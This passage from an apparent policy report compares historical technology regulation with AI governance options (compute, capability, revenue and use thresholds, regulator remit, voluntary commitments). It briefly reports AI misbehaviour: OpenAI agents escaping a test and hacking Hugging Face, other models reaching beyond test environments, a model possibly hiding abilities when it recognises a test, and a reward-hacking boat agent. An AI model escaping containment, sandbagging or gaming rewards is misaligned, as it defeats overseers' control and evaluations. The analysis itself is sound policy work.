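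Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, modelled the cost difference between a well-run US plant and a typical one, both entering service in 1987. They attributed 22.2% of the extra cost to the regulator and 40.6% to design and management. These shares depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The comparison also leaves out any regulatory cost that both plants shared, so it can't show how much regulation added to the price of nuclear power.

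The French experience does not settle the question either. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* compares 91 US reactors with 66 French ones and shows that US costs and construction times rose sharply. The Breakthrough Institute accepts that costs also rose in France, though more slowly. But France had both a state-owned industry and different regulators, and either could explain why its costs rose more slowly.

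Winter and Bullock suggest that regulatory barriers, by making nuclear power so expensive, have probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. This is a strong warning that caution can do hidden harm, but the estimate depends on how much cheaper nuclear power would have been under lighter rules, which the other studies dispute.

Much of the damage to nuclear power came from requirements that changed while plants were half built, so builders had to redo work. Nuclear power is therefore an example of costly late control as well as strict early control. It also fits Collingridge's warning about large units with long lead times.

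### Home taping and the early internet

In the late 1980s, digital tape recorders let people make nearly perfect copies of music at home. The music industry considered this a threat to its existence, according to *I'm in Love with My Car*, an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. At a hearing in 1990, the U.S. Senate considered a bill to require a chip in every digital tape recorder. The chip would let people copy an original recording but not copy the copy.

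Congress adopted a broader version in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The Act required copy controls in digital recorders and put a royalty on the recorders and blank media. In return, it barred copyright lawsuits against people who copied music for private use.

Congress understood tape well, but people soon stopped using it. In Winter and Bullock's view, the personal computer made the Audio Home Recording Act mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. *Music Piracy and the Audio Home Recording Act* (Hall, 2002) describes how music companies and electronics manufacturers were fighting again by 2002, this time over computers and the internet. The Act did settle an argument about home taping that had gone on for nearly twenty years, but it did not control digital copying.

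The US government was more restrained with the internet. Section 230, a 1996 law, protected websites from most liability for what their users posted, and in 1997 the Clinton administration said the private sector should lead the development of online commerce. Winter and Bullock think this approach has aged better than the taping law.

That judgment about innovation is reasonable, but nobody can observe how the internet would have developed under early privacy rules. Opponents of regulation can blame the loss of apps after the EU's privacy law took effect on the law's strictness. Supporters can reply that companies had already built their products around collecting data, and that rules in the 1990s would have been cheaper to follow.

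### Early and late control compared

| Case | When control began | What people knew | Who held the power | What it changed | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974–76, before any known harm | Possible dangers, but no measured risk | Scientists, then the NIH as funder | A pause, then containment rules that the NIH soon relaxed | Whether the precautions were necessary, and who should have decided |
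| Embryo research in Britain | 1990, before laboratories could reach the limit | How an embryo develops in its first weeks | Parliament and a licensing authority | A 14-day limit and a licence for each project | Whether to extend the limit |
| US medicines | 1938 and 1962, after disasters | Deaths and birth defects | Congress and the FDA | Proof of safety, then also of effectiveness | How many valuable drugs patients lost |
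| US nuclear power | 1946, before commercial reactors | The power of the bomb, but little about power stations | The federal government | A state monopoly, then licences and growing safety rules | How much the rules raised costs |
| Home taping | 1992, soon after digital recorders appeared | How people copied tapes, but not how they would share files | Congress | Copy controls, royalties and protection for home tapers | Whether the lighter approach to the internet was better |

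Britain's embryo limit and the taping law both came early and had legal force, but only the embryo limit lasted, so timing alone does not explain the difference. The embryo limit depends on a stage of human development, which does not change as laboratories improve. People could get around the taping law by buying a type of machine it did not cover.

Who could change a rule also mattered. The NIH could revise its own guidelines and did so within three years. Drug companies and patients waited much longer for faster approval, partly because the FDA denied for years that there was a problem. Both cases support Collingridge's advice to choose decisions that people can correct easily, and that advice applies to laws as much as to technologies.

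### How far do the comparisons apply to AI?

The NIH had influence because biologists needed its money. Leading AI companies raise money from investors, so a similar condition on research grants would hardly affect them, although a condition on federal contracts might. But very few companies build frontier models, so an authority could supervise them far more easily than it could supervise every company that adapts a model or every person who downloads one.

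AI differs from medicines and reactors most in how easily it can be copied. A company has to build a reactor or manufacture a drug, but anyone can download and copy published model weights, much like music. The chip in a digital tape recorder could not stop people from copying songs on a computer without one, and safeguards in a published model stop working once somebody removes them. The methods used to control drugs and reactors therefore suit AI best while the developer holds the only copy.

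AI also changes faster. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the FDA's 60-day review period from 1938 would cover a little over half of one doubling, and the 180 days that the 1962 law allowed for a decision would cover more than one and a half. An AI rule could last longer if, like the embryo limit, it depended on something that does not change with each new model. But no test of AI ability is yet as clear or as hard to manipulate as the primitive streak.

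Thalidomide's harm fell on the people who took it and their families, so the FDA could protect most Americans by refusing to let a company sell it, even while more than 40 other countries allowed it. National approval works less well when the harm crosses borders. A criminal can use an AI model released in one country to attack a hospital in another. Recombinant DNA is closer to AI because a dangerous organism could have spread from any country's laboratories, and scientists on both sides of the Atlantic coordinated their rules.

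These five cases are also a biased sample. They are well known because they involved a disaster, a famous meeting or a widely mocked law. Rules that worked without attracting notice, and unregulated technologies that caused no trouble, rarely become examples.

Authors' choices about which cases to cover can mislead readers about how well early control works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments wrote 100 early rules and 20 of them failed badly. If authors write about half of the failures and a tenth of the rest, readers will hear of ten failures and eight other rules. More than half of the rules they hear about will be failures, even though only one in five failed. If authors instead prefer stories about disasters that a rule could have prevented, early control will look better than it is.

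To estimate how often early control works, researchers would have to study every technology that prompted proposals for early rules in a given period, even where legislatures rejected the proposals. They would also have to decide what counts as success before looking at the results.

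## Which models, companies and activities should be covered?

Legislators have used five kinds of test to decide what AI laws cover: how much computing power went into training a model, what the model can do, how big its developer is, what people use the model for, and what the developer is doing with it at the time. Many laws combine two or more of these. Legislators have to choose what to measure because AI has no natural dividing line like the one behind Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research.

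### Computing power

A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

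Officials can apply a computing-power threshold before anyone has tested the model, because developers plan their computing power before a training run begins. A high threshold also exempts most AI companies. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, SB 53, which adds a revenue test, applies to only a handful of companies.

But the number of operations used to train a model doesn't measure what it has learned. A small model trained on the genetic sequences of viruses could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, addressed this with a second threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), discusses both thresholds.

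Developers can stay below a training-compute threshold by finding more efficient training methods, even if they aren't trying to avoid the law. They can also let a finished model compute for longer while it answers. Leicht pointed out that a training threshold does not measure this additional computation.

### Measured ability

The US executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and doesn't mention training compute. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The text in the Federal Register gives no number, so outsiders can't look up a fixed meaning for the term. A developer may, but need not, ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.

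A test like this can identify models with a dangerous skill regardless of their cost, but it can miss dangers it doesn't measure. For example, the order would not cover a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking.

Keeping the threshold secret makes the test harder to game, since a developer can't easily train a model to score just below it. But the order lets officials share their assessments with developers, which weakens that protection. Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

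Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations considers this definition both the most consequential part of the order and the hardest to carry out. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, he explains that a model can look unremarkable when tested alone but become a potent hacking tool once connected to other software and real networks. He would therefore assess whole systems, and would consider autonomous operation and scientific reasoning as well as cyber skills. The order refers more narrowly to the cyber capabilities of models. Nguyen also warns against covering too much, because few people can do this work and too many evaluations would exhaust them.

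Another way to measure ability is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest part of its training. A developer can calculate it before post-training begins. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this figure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code.

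A limit on pretraining loss could have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and let through o3, a stronger model. GPT-4.5 had the better loss, but 机器之心 reports that it scored only 137 on Anthropic's combined index of many benchmarks, against 149 for o3. Kaplan also thinks a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for loss. To look worse on a broad index of abilities, the developer would have to sell a worse product or falsify its results. A broad index is therefore the better basis for a rule, although a model could still evade the rule by recognising a test and hiding its abilities.

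### The size of the developer

SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In July 2025, a committee of the California State Assembly added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening startups. By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million in response to opponents of the bill, according to a later analysis from the California State Assembly (2025).

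Officials can check revenue against a company's accounts, and SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't avoid the revenue threshold by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. But revenue is a poor guide to a company's research, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train a very capable model and still count as small.

Spending is a better measure of that laboratory. The California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* used the cost of training. It also covered some modified models, but only if the modification cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices, as reasonably assessed by the developer. The bill would have raised its dollar amounts with inflation every year, which is the wrong direction because reaching a given level of ability tends to get cheaper.

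California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, uses a much higher figure. Its main limits would apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over 12 months, including staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill but worry that only research on models above the compute threshold counts towards the $1 billion. A company could easily fall below the spending threshold by moving some of its research to smaller models.

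### The type of use

The EU's AI Act also lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing loan applications and marking exams. These rules cover a system because of its purpose, even if it is small and its maker is unknown. Rules on how AI is used apply close to the people who may be harmed, and regulators often already know the field. Koonin, who doubts that any country can control AI development, accepts rules of this kind.

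They are much weaker against misuse, because a criminal who asks a chatbot for help with an attack doesn't declare a purpose. They also don't cover most of a developer's use of a model in its own research. Suppliers can sometimes avoid them by describing a product differently. The Act generally exempts a system that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a standard format, so a supplier may present a product that ranks applicants as one that only organises their papers.

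A definition of use can also be too broad. LawAI's article describes Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in the United States. The law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses AI, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself "without the active intervention of a human operator". Commentators soon noticed that the definition covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a more detailed definition to avoid effectively banning most new models.

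### The stage of activity

Public release is the easiest stage for a law to define, but it can come too late. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a state law the company had previously opposed.

SB 53 covers some internal use through the quarterly risk summaries that large developers send to the state. SB 27 would go further by restricting one kind of internal use. For a set period after last changing a frontier model's weights, a developer could not use the model to automate frontier AI research, though it could train the model, test it, sell access to it and run it for safety and security. Customers might therefore get a model before the company's own researchers could use it fully. The bill doesn't yet specify how long the period would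 be.

Lifland and colleagues identify two ways around the wait. The developer could do its research with models below 10²⁵ operations, which are exempt. Or a startup could use the new model for AI research without delay, and the results could reach the developer. The bill's wording on what counts as automating research is also vague enough to make enforcement difficult.

Any rule on internal use needs evidence from inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three kinds: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A law could use the first as a trigger, increasing a company's duties as AI did more of the research. But a company that faced stricter rules above a certain share would have a reason to overstate how much its human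 staff did. Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators monitor these figures, which would make overstatement harder.

### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose the company in California trained Heron with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and had revenue of $2 billion last year. It has never trained anything larger, and Heron is poor at hacking.

Under EU law, Heron is at six times the threshold, so the presumption applies unless the company persuades the Commission otherwise.

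Heron is not a frontier model under California's SB 53 because its training compute is only 60% of the threshold. The company's revenue is four times the state's limit, but the revenue test applies only to developers of frontier models. If the company had also trained a larger model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would be a large frontier developer, but Heron still wouldn't be a frontier model.

Under the US order, Heron's coverage depends only on its score on the classified cyber test, not on its compute or its maker's revenue. This version scores too low to be a covered frontier model, but a version with the same training compute and much better hacking skills could be covered.

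The table changes one or two facts at a time.

| Version of Heron | EU presumption (10²⁵) | California (10²⁶ and $500 million) | US order (cyber test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁵ operations, poor at hacking | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Same, but excellent at hacking | Applies | Doesn't apply | Applies if the score is high enough and the developer takes part |
| Poor at hacking, with another 5 × 10²⁵ operations of post-training | Applies | Applies, with the duties of a large developer | Doesn't apply |
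| Same post-training, but revenue of $50 million | Applies | Applies, with fewer duties | Doesn't apply |
| 8 × 10²⁴ operations, excellent at hacking | Doesn't apply, but the Commission could still designate the model | Doesn't apply | Applies if the score is high enough and the developer takes part |

The EU can make exceptions to its threshold in both directions, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a smaller model that seems comparably capable. California's threshold is fixed, which is more predictable for companies but means the state can't add a dangerous model just below it.

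### How a good measure goes bad

LawAI's article calls the general difficulty the governance misspecification problem. A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for the legislator's real concern, and a rule is misspecified when it relies on a proxy that doesn't serve the rule's purpose. The name comes from AI safety research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers wanted an AI agent to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for points, so it drove in circles collecting bonuses, crashed repeatedly and never finished the race.

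Imperfect proxies are often worth using. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but people can follow and enforce it much more consistently than an order to drive safely. Proxies are riskiest with a new technology, because one that works when legislators choose it may stop working soon afterwards.

US export controls on supercomputers are the closest precedent for compute thresholds. In 1991 the government restricted exports of any computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so officials raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85 billion. By the late 1990s, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. No limit on a single machine could prevent that, yet the government kept the measure until 2006.

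A training-compute threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time, because cheaper chips bring more companies with unremarkable models over it while better training methods let developers build dangerous models without reaching it. In an early example from LawAI's article, the cost of training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021.

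In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research as a whole. Running experiments and generating synthetic data also use computing power.

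In California and New York, a model can therefore be among the best in the world and still fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model. Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded the compute threshold, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). If even one did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, but the law's frontier-model duties still don't cover its smaller models.

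Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This claim is harder to assess because the agents involved belonged to OpenAI, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know how much computing power other developers use.

### Would a lower threshold fix it?

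Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. AB 1, a California bill, would rewrite SB 53 to use that figure, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If it passed, Heron would count as a frontier model in California as well as in the EU.

Lowering the threshold tenfold would help for a limited time. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a rate invented for illustration. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. The lower threshold would therefore offset a little more than two years of progress.

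David Sacks objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is far too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. He made this comparison on 30 November. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened it, because most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the proposed threshold and may not have exceeded it at all. Sacks still has a point about smaller companies, since cheaper chips will bring more of them over any fixed threshold. A revenue or spending test can exempt them, provided that legislators don't also exempt a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

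McCandlish thinks the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes its training is more efficient and more of its models would fall between the two thresholds. That would be some evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants the change to burden its competitors. But outsiders can't check his claim while developers keep their training figures secret, so a regulator that uses compute thresholds needs the right to inspect those figures.

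LawAI's article recommends writing a threshold's purpose into the law, reviewing the threshold often and letting an agency change it quickly. Its best example of a quick change comes from chip exports. After the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them there. The Commerce Department then extended the controls to the modified chips with a rule that took effect in less than a week, but it took a year to issue that rule, and China could buy the chips in the meantime.

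### Should the law cover companies instead of models?

Kaplan's figures strengthen the case for focusing regulation on the company. A developer replaces its models every few months but usually keeps the same security systems, managers and research programme. Duties based on the company's size and activities still apply if Heron's successor needs only half as much training. They can also cover research methods, internal agents and models that are never released.

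Company-wide duties suit some dangers particularly well. The theft of one model's weights usually indicates a weakness in the company's security that may expose all its models. A company also can't avoid these duties by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones.

The main weakness of regulating companies by how much they spend is that danger doesn't always come from large companies. DeepSeek's apparently cheap training run suggests that a rule for companies spending $1 billion could miss a capable competitor. A small group could also take a published model and train it for a harmful purpose. And unless the law limited the rules to certain activities, a large company would have to apply rules written for its most dangerous work to laboratories that do no such work.

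SB 27 shows how hard it is to write a rule that doesn't refer to models. It starts with a company's spending but still uses the 10²⁵ threshold to define frontier research. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. If the exemption were removed without a replacement, officials would have to decide case by case which research is close enough to the frontier to count.

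A law can also cover companies other than the developer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on developers, while SB 1047 would have extended them to companies that supply computing power and to auditors. Cloud providers could help officials notice a large training run by a company that isn't on any list, but they would see less of what a developer does in its own data centres.

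One law can use these tests for different purposes. Spending could determine which companies must keep records and admit inspectors, and measured ability could determine which models need stronger safeguards. A small developer would then be exempt from routine reporting but would still need stronger safeguards if its model turned out to be dangerous. Someone would have to test the model to find that out, however, and the developer might be the only one who knew it existed.

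### How broad should the oversight body's remit be?

A government can give this work to a new agency or divide it among existing ones. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September California's governor told existing agencies to draft safety rules, including a "kill switch" requirement like one in the bill he vetoed in 2024. AB 1 would add a specialised California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. SB 27 would instead rely on the Office of Emergency Services, which could limit the rate of AI progress from July 2027.

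Existing agencies already have legal powers and know the industries where people use AI. A medical regulator understands hospitals better than a new AI office would. But if ten agencies each need experts who can examine a frontier model, they will compete for the same few people, and no agency may be responsible for a general-purpose model. Responsibility can also go to whichever office has staff to spare. The June order gave the Treasury a prominent part in cybersecurity, and Matthew Ferren suggests this may be because it is one of the few places with capacity left.

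In the EU, an office in the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most high-risk uses. This lets the EU concentrate its technical experts in one place, but a fault that begins in a model and causes harm in a bank could involve both the office and a national authority.

The second choice is whether the body should deal only with catastrophes. SB 53 takes this narrow approach. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. If a chatbot harmed one person in each of a thousand separate conversations, this would not meet the definition, although the total harm could be greater.

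Limiting a regulator to catastrophic risks gives a small staff a clear priority and is easier to get through a divided legislature. It also limits the regulator's experience, because catastrophes are rare. Covering everyday harms as well would give inspectors regular practice and might reveal faults that could later cause something worse. But it would also bring constant complaints from identifiable victims, which might lead officials to neglect the remote risk of catastrophe. A regulator with both tasks would probably need separate staff and money for each.

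Legislators are already considering both kinds of harm. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes December's proposals as ranging from AI that improves itself to the protection of workers' and consumers' data. AB 1 would add recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, to the catastrophic category. For three years, a draft federal bill would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. State laws on particular uses would have a better chance of surviving, so the choice between a model test and a use test may also determine whether the states or the federal government have authority.

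Whoever can change a definition can also widen the regulator's remit. In the EU, the Commission can amend the compute threshold, but either the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. In California, an early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer. Legislators removed that power, and a state department now reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes. With that power, the attorney general could have responded faster to Kaplan's disclosure, but might also have covered companies the legislature meant to leave out.

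The NSA director has the most discretion over coverage, because the test for a covered frontier model is classified and can be changed without a vote. That matters little while developers take part voluntarily. But if Congress later used the same definition to impose binding duties, the director could decide which companies had to comply, and those companies might not be able to see the test.

A legislature could let an agency change technical numbers but reserve for itself any decision to add a new kind of harm. Even then, lowering a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²³ operations could take the agency from overseeing a few frontier laboratories to regulating much of the software industry. A law could prevent this by limiting how far the agency may move the threshold without a legislative vote.

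## Does guidance without legal force change what companies do?

A legislature that can't agree on which models to regulate can still ask companies for promises. Promises are quick to make and easy to revise, and they let companies try out a practice before a law requires it. But nobody can fine a company for breaking one, so guidance works only if ignoring it has some other consequence.

### How guidance can work without a penalty

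Publicity is the most familiar pressure. A public promise gives journalists, employees and customers a standard to hold a company to, and AI companies need to regain some trust. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. But publicity works only against failures that outsiders can see, so a company that skips a safety test before internal use risks little bad press.

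A public promise can also create a legal risk. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims about AI under ordinary consumer protection law. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites the FTC's cases against DoNotPay and Air AI over claims the companies could not substantiate. A developer that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor might face a similar case, while one that never promised an audit would not.

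Courts can give guidance some force too. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a widely accepted standard is evidence of what reasonable care requires. BBB National Programs gives the example of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that is now a common reference. The organisation promotes industry self-regulation, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary standards matter, but this legal point is conventional. Courts can also require more than an industry usually does. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though few tug companies supplied them.

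The prospect of a lawsuit can also weaken guidance. If a court may later compare a company's conduct with its written policy, the company's lawyers have a reason to write "aims to" instead of "will".

A government can go further and buy only from companies that follow its guidance, much as the NIH made its 1976 guidelines a condition of research grants. This works only on developers that want the government's business enough to accept the conditions. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act.

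Insurers could charge careful companies less or refuse to cover careless ones, but they would need to know which precautions reduce losses. They have long records of factory fires but almost none of accidents with frontier models, and the worst harms could exceed what any insurer could pay. Insurance is therefore more likely to influence businesses that use AI than the laboratories that build it.

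Finally, companies may keep a promise to avoid a law. This gives the industry as a whole a good reason to keep it, but each company a weaker one. Suppose a law would cost each of six companies 60, and Congress has a 50% chance of passing it if the companies do nothing and a 30% chance if they all keep a voluntary promise. If all six keep the promise, each spends 5 and cuts its expected cost from the law by 12, so they all gain.

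Now suppose one company breaks the promise, and the scandal raises the chance of a law to 35%. The six companies' combined expected costs rise by 18, but the company that broke the promise bears just 3 of that, less than the 5 it saved. If it also lost a contract worth more than 2, keeping the promise would have been the better choice. The threat of a law therefore works best when a company that breaks the promise also faces some consequence of its own, and it stops working if companies think no law is coming.

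### Why companies may do less than they promised

Many promises are too vague to break. In 2023, AI companies told the White House they would "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A company could arguably keep that promise by hiring ten people or by giving an existing manager a new title.

Often nobody checks whether companies follow the guidance, either. In 2021 Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant published a survey of 634 soft-law programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019, including principles, standards and codes of conduct. Fewer than a third of the programmes mentioned any way of enforcing or implementing their provisions. The survey covered the programmes' text, not anyone's behaviour, so it would have missed any checks that weren't described and counted any that were announced but never used.

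Competition makes promises harder to keep. A company that spends an extra month on tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a company that never signed avoids that risk. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows for this pressure. Under the April 2025 version, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promises to say so publicly.

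### What happened to the promises of 2023?

The most detailed study of compliance concerns commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies. Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) lists the seven that signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. There were eight commitments:

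- Test models for dangers, using both staff and outsiders.
- Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
- Protect unreleased model weights.
- Reward outsiders who report flaws.
- Help people identify AI-generated content.
- Report publicly on what models can and can't do.
- Study the risks that AI poses to society.
- Use AI to address society's greatest challenges.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

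The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The three indicators for that commitment were describing cybersecurity for the weights, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting which staff can access the weights.

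A company that scored zero on security may still have had security measures but kept them secret to avoid helping thieves. None of the companies had promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. Some signatories also hardly develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. A point shows that a company published a suitable document, but not that the practice it described worked. OpenAI had the highest score, yet in 2026, well after the scoring ended, its agents escaped a test and hacked another company.

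The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of them set up shortly after the July announcement. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher. These findings largely overlap, because the Forum's six members were among the first seven signatories. The six are also large companies that publish a great deal, and the commitments fit their business better than that of an office software maker, for example. The scores can't show whether Forum membership, early signing or these other traits explain the better results.

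The scores also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did. The researchers' automated search covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first signatures, so some points may reflect practices companies had adopted before they signed. Measuring the effect would require a similar score from before the promises, or a comparable group of companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months explaining what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

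The commitments' limited scope also let companies avoid them. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than anything the industry had released, so a company slightly behind the leader could release its best model yet without the commitments applying. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best, which fixed that problem but still excluded all models already on sale.

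### Did more specific promises do better?

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was easier for outsiders to check. Each would publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain which risks the company considered intolerable and what it would do if it couldn't reduce them enough. Four more companies signed later. xAI had published only a draft by the Paris deadline. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to METR.

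Companies probably kept this promise fairly well because anyone can see whether a framework exists. It is harder to see whether a company follows its framework, because the evidence is in internal test results and release decisions. Each company also chose its own limits, so one that narrowly fails to meet a strict limit can look worse than one that easily meets a loose one. Still, the frameworks had a lasting effect on regulation. When California's SB 53 required large developers to publish frameworks, many already had one to adapt.

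The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, compares companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. Outside experts grade developers in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control far more capable systems. The index doesn't test whether a company kept a particular promise, so a low grade can mean the company never promised enough. The grades also depend on what the experts consider adequate, and they have less evidence about companies that don't answer the questionnaire.

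All these assessments rely heavily on what companies choose to reveal. They detect missing documents well but neglected safeguards much less reliably, and they can't show whether a company would have behaved differently without the promise.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording to a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments.

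The companies largely wrote the accord themselves. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, describes reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated a draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped to gather support. Administration officials also helped shape the text. It has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four commitments in more detail:

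1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator.** It makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
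4. **An independent committee of the board.** It receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Banks have a similar structure of controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight. But they also answer to a public supervisor that can penalise them, and the accord creates no such supervisor.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law over time. The original text had no dates or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", while xAI's Elon Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

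Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text. Both companies had signed in July 2023 and were among the six that Wang and colleagues scored highest, which suggests that careless companies are not the only ones that stay out. No Chinese developer signed either.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the first deadlines

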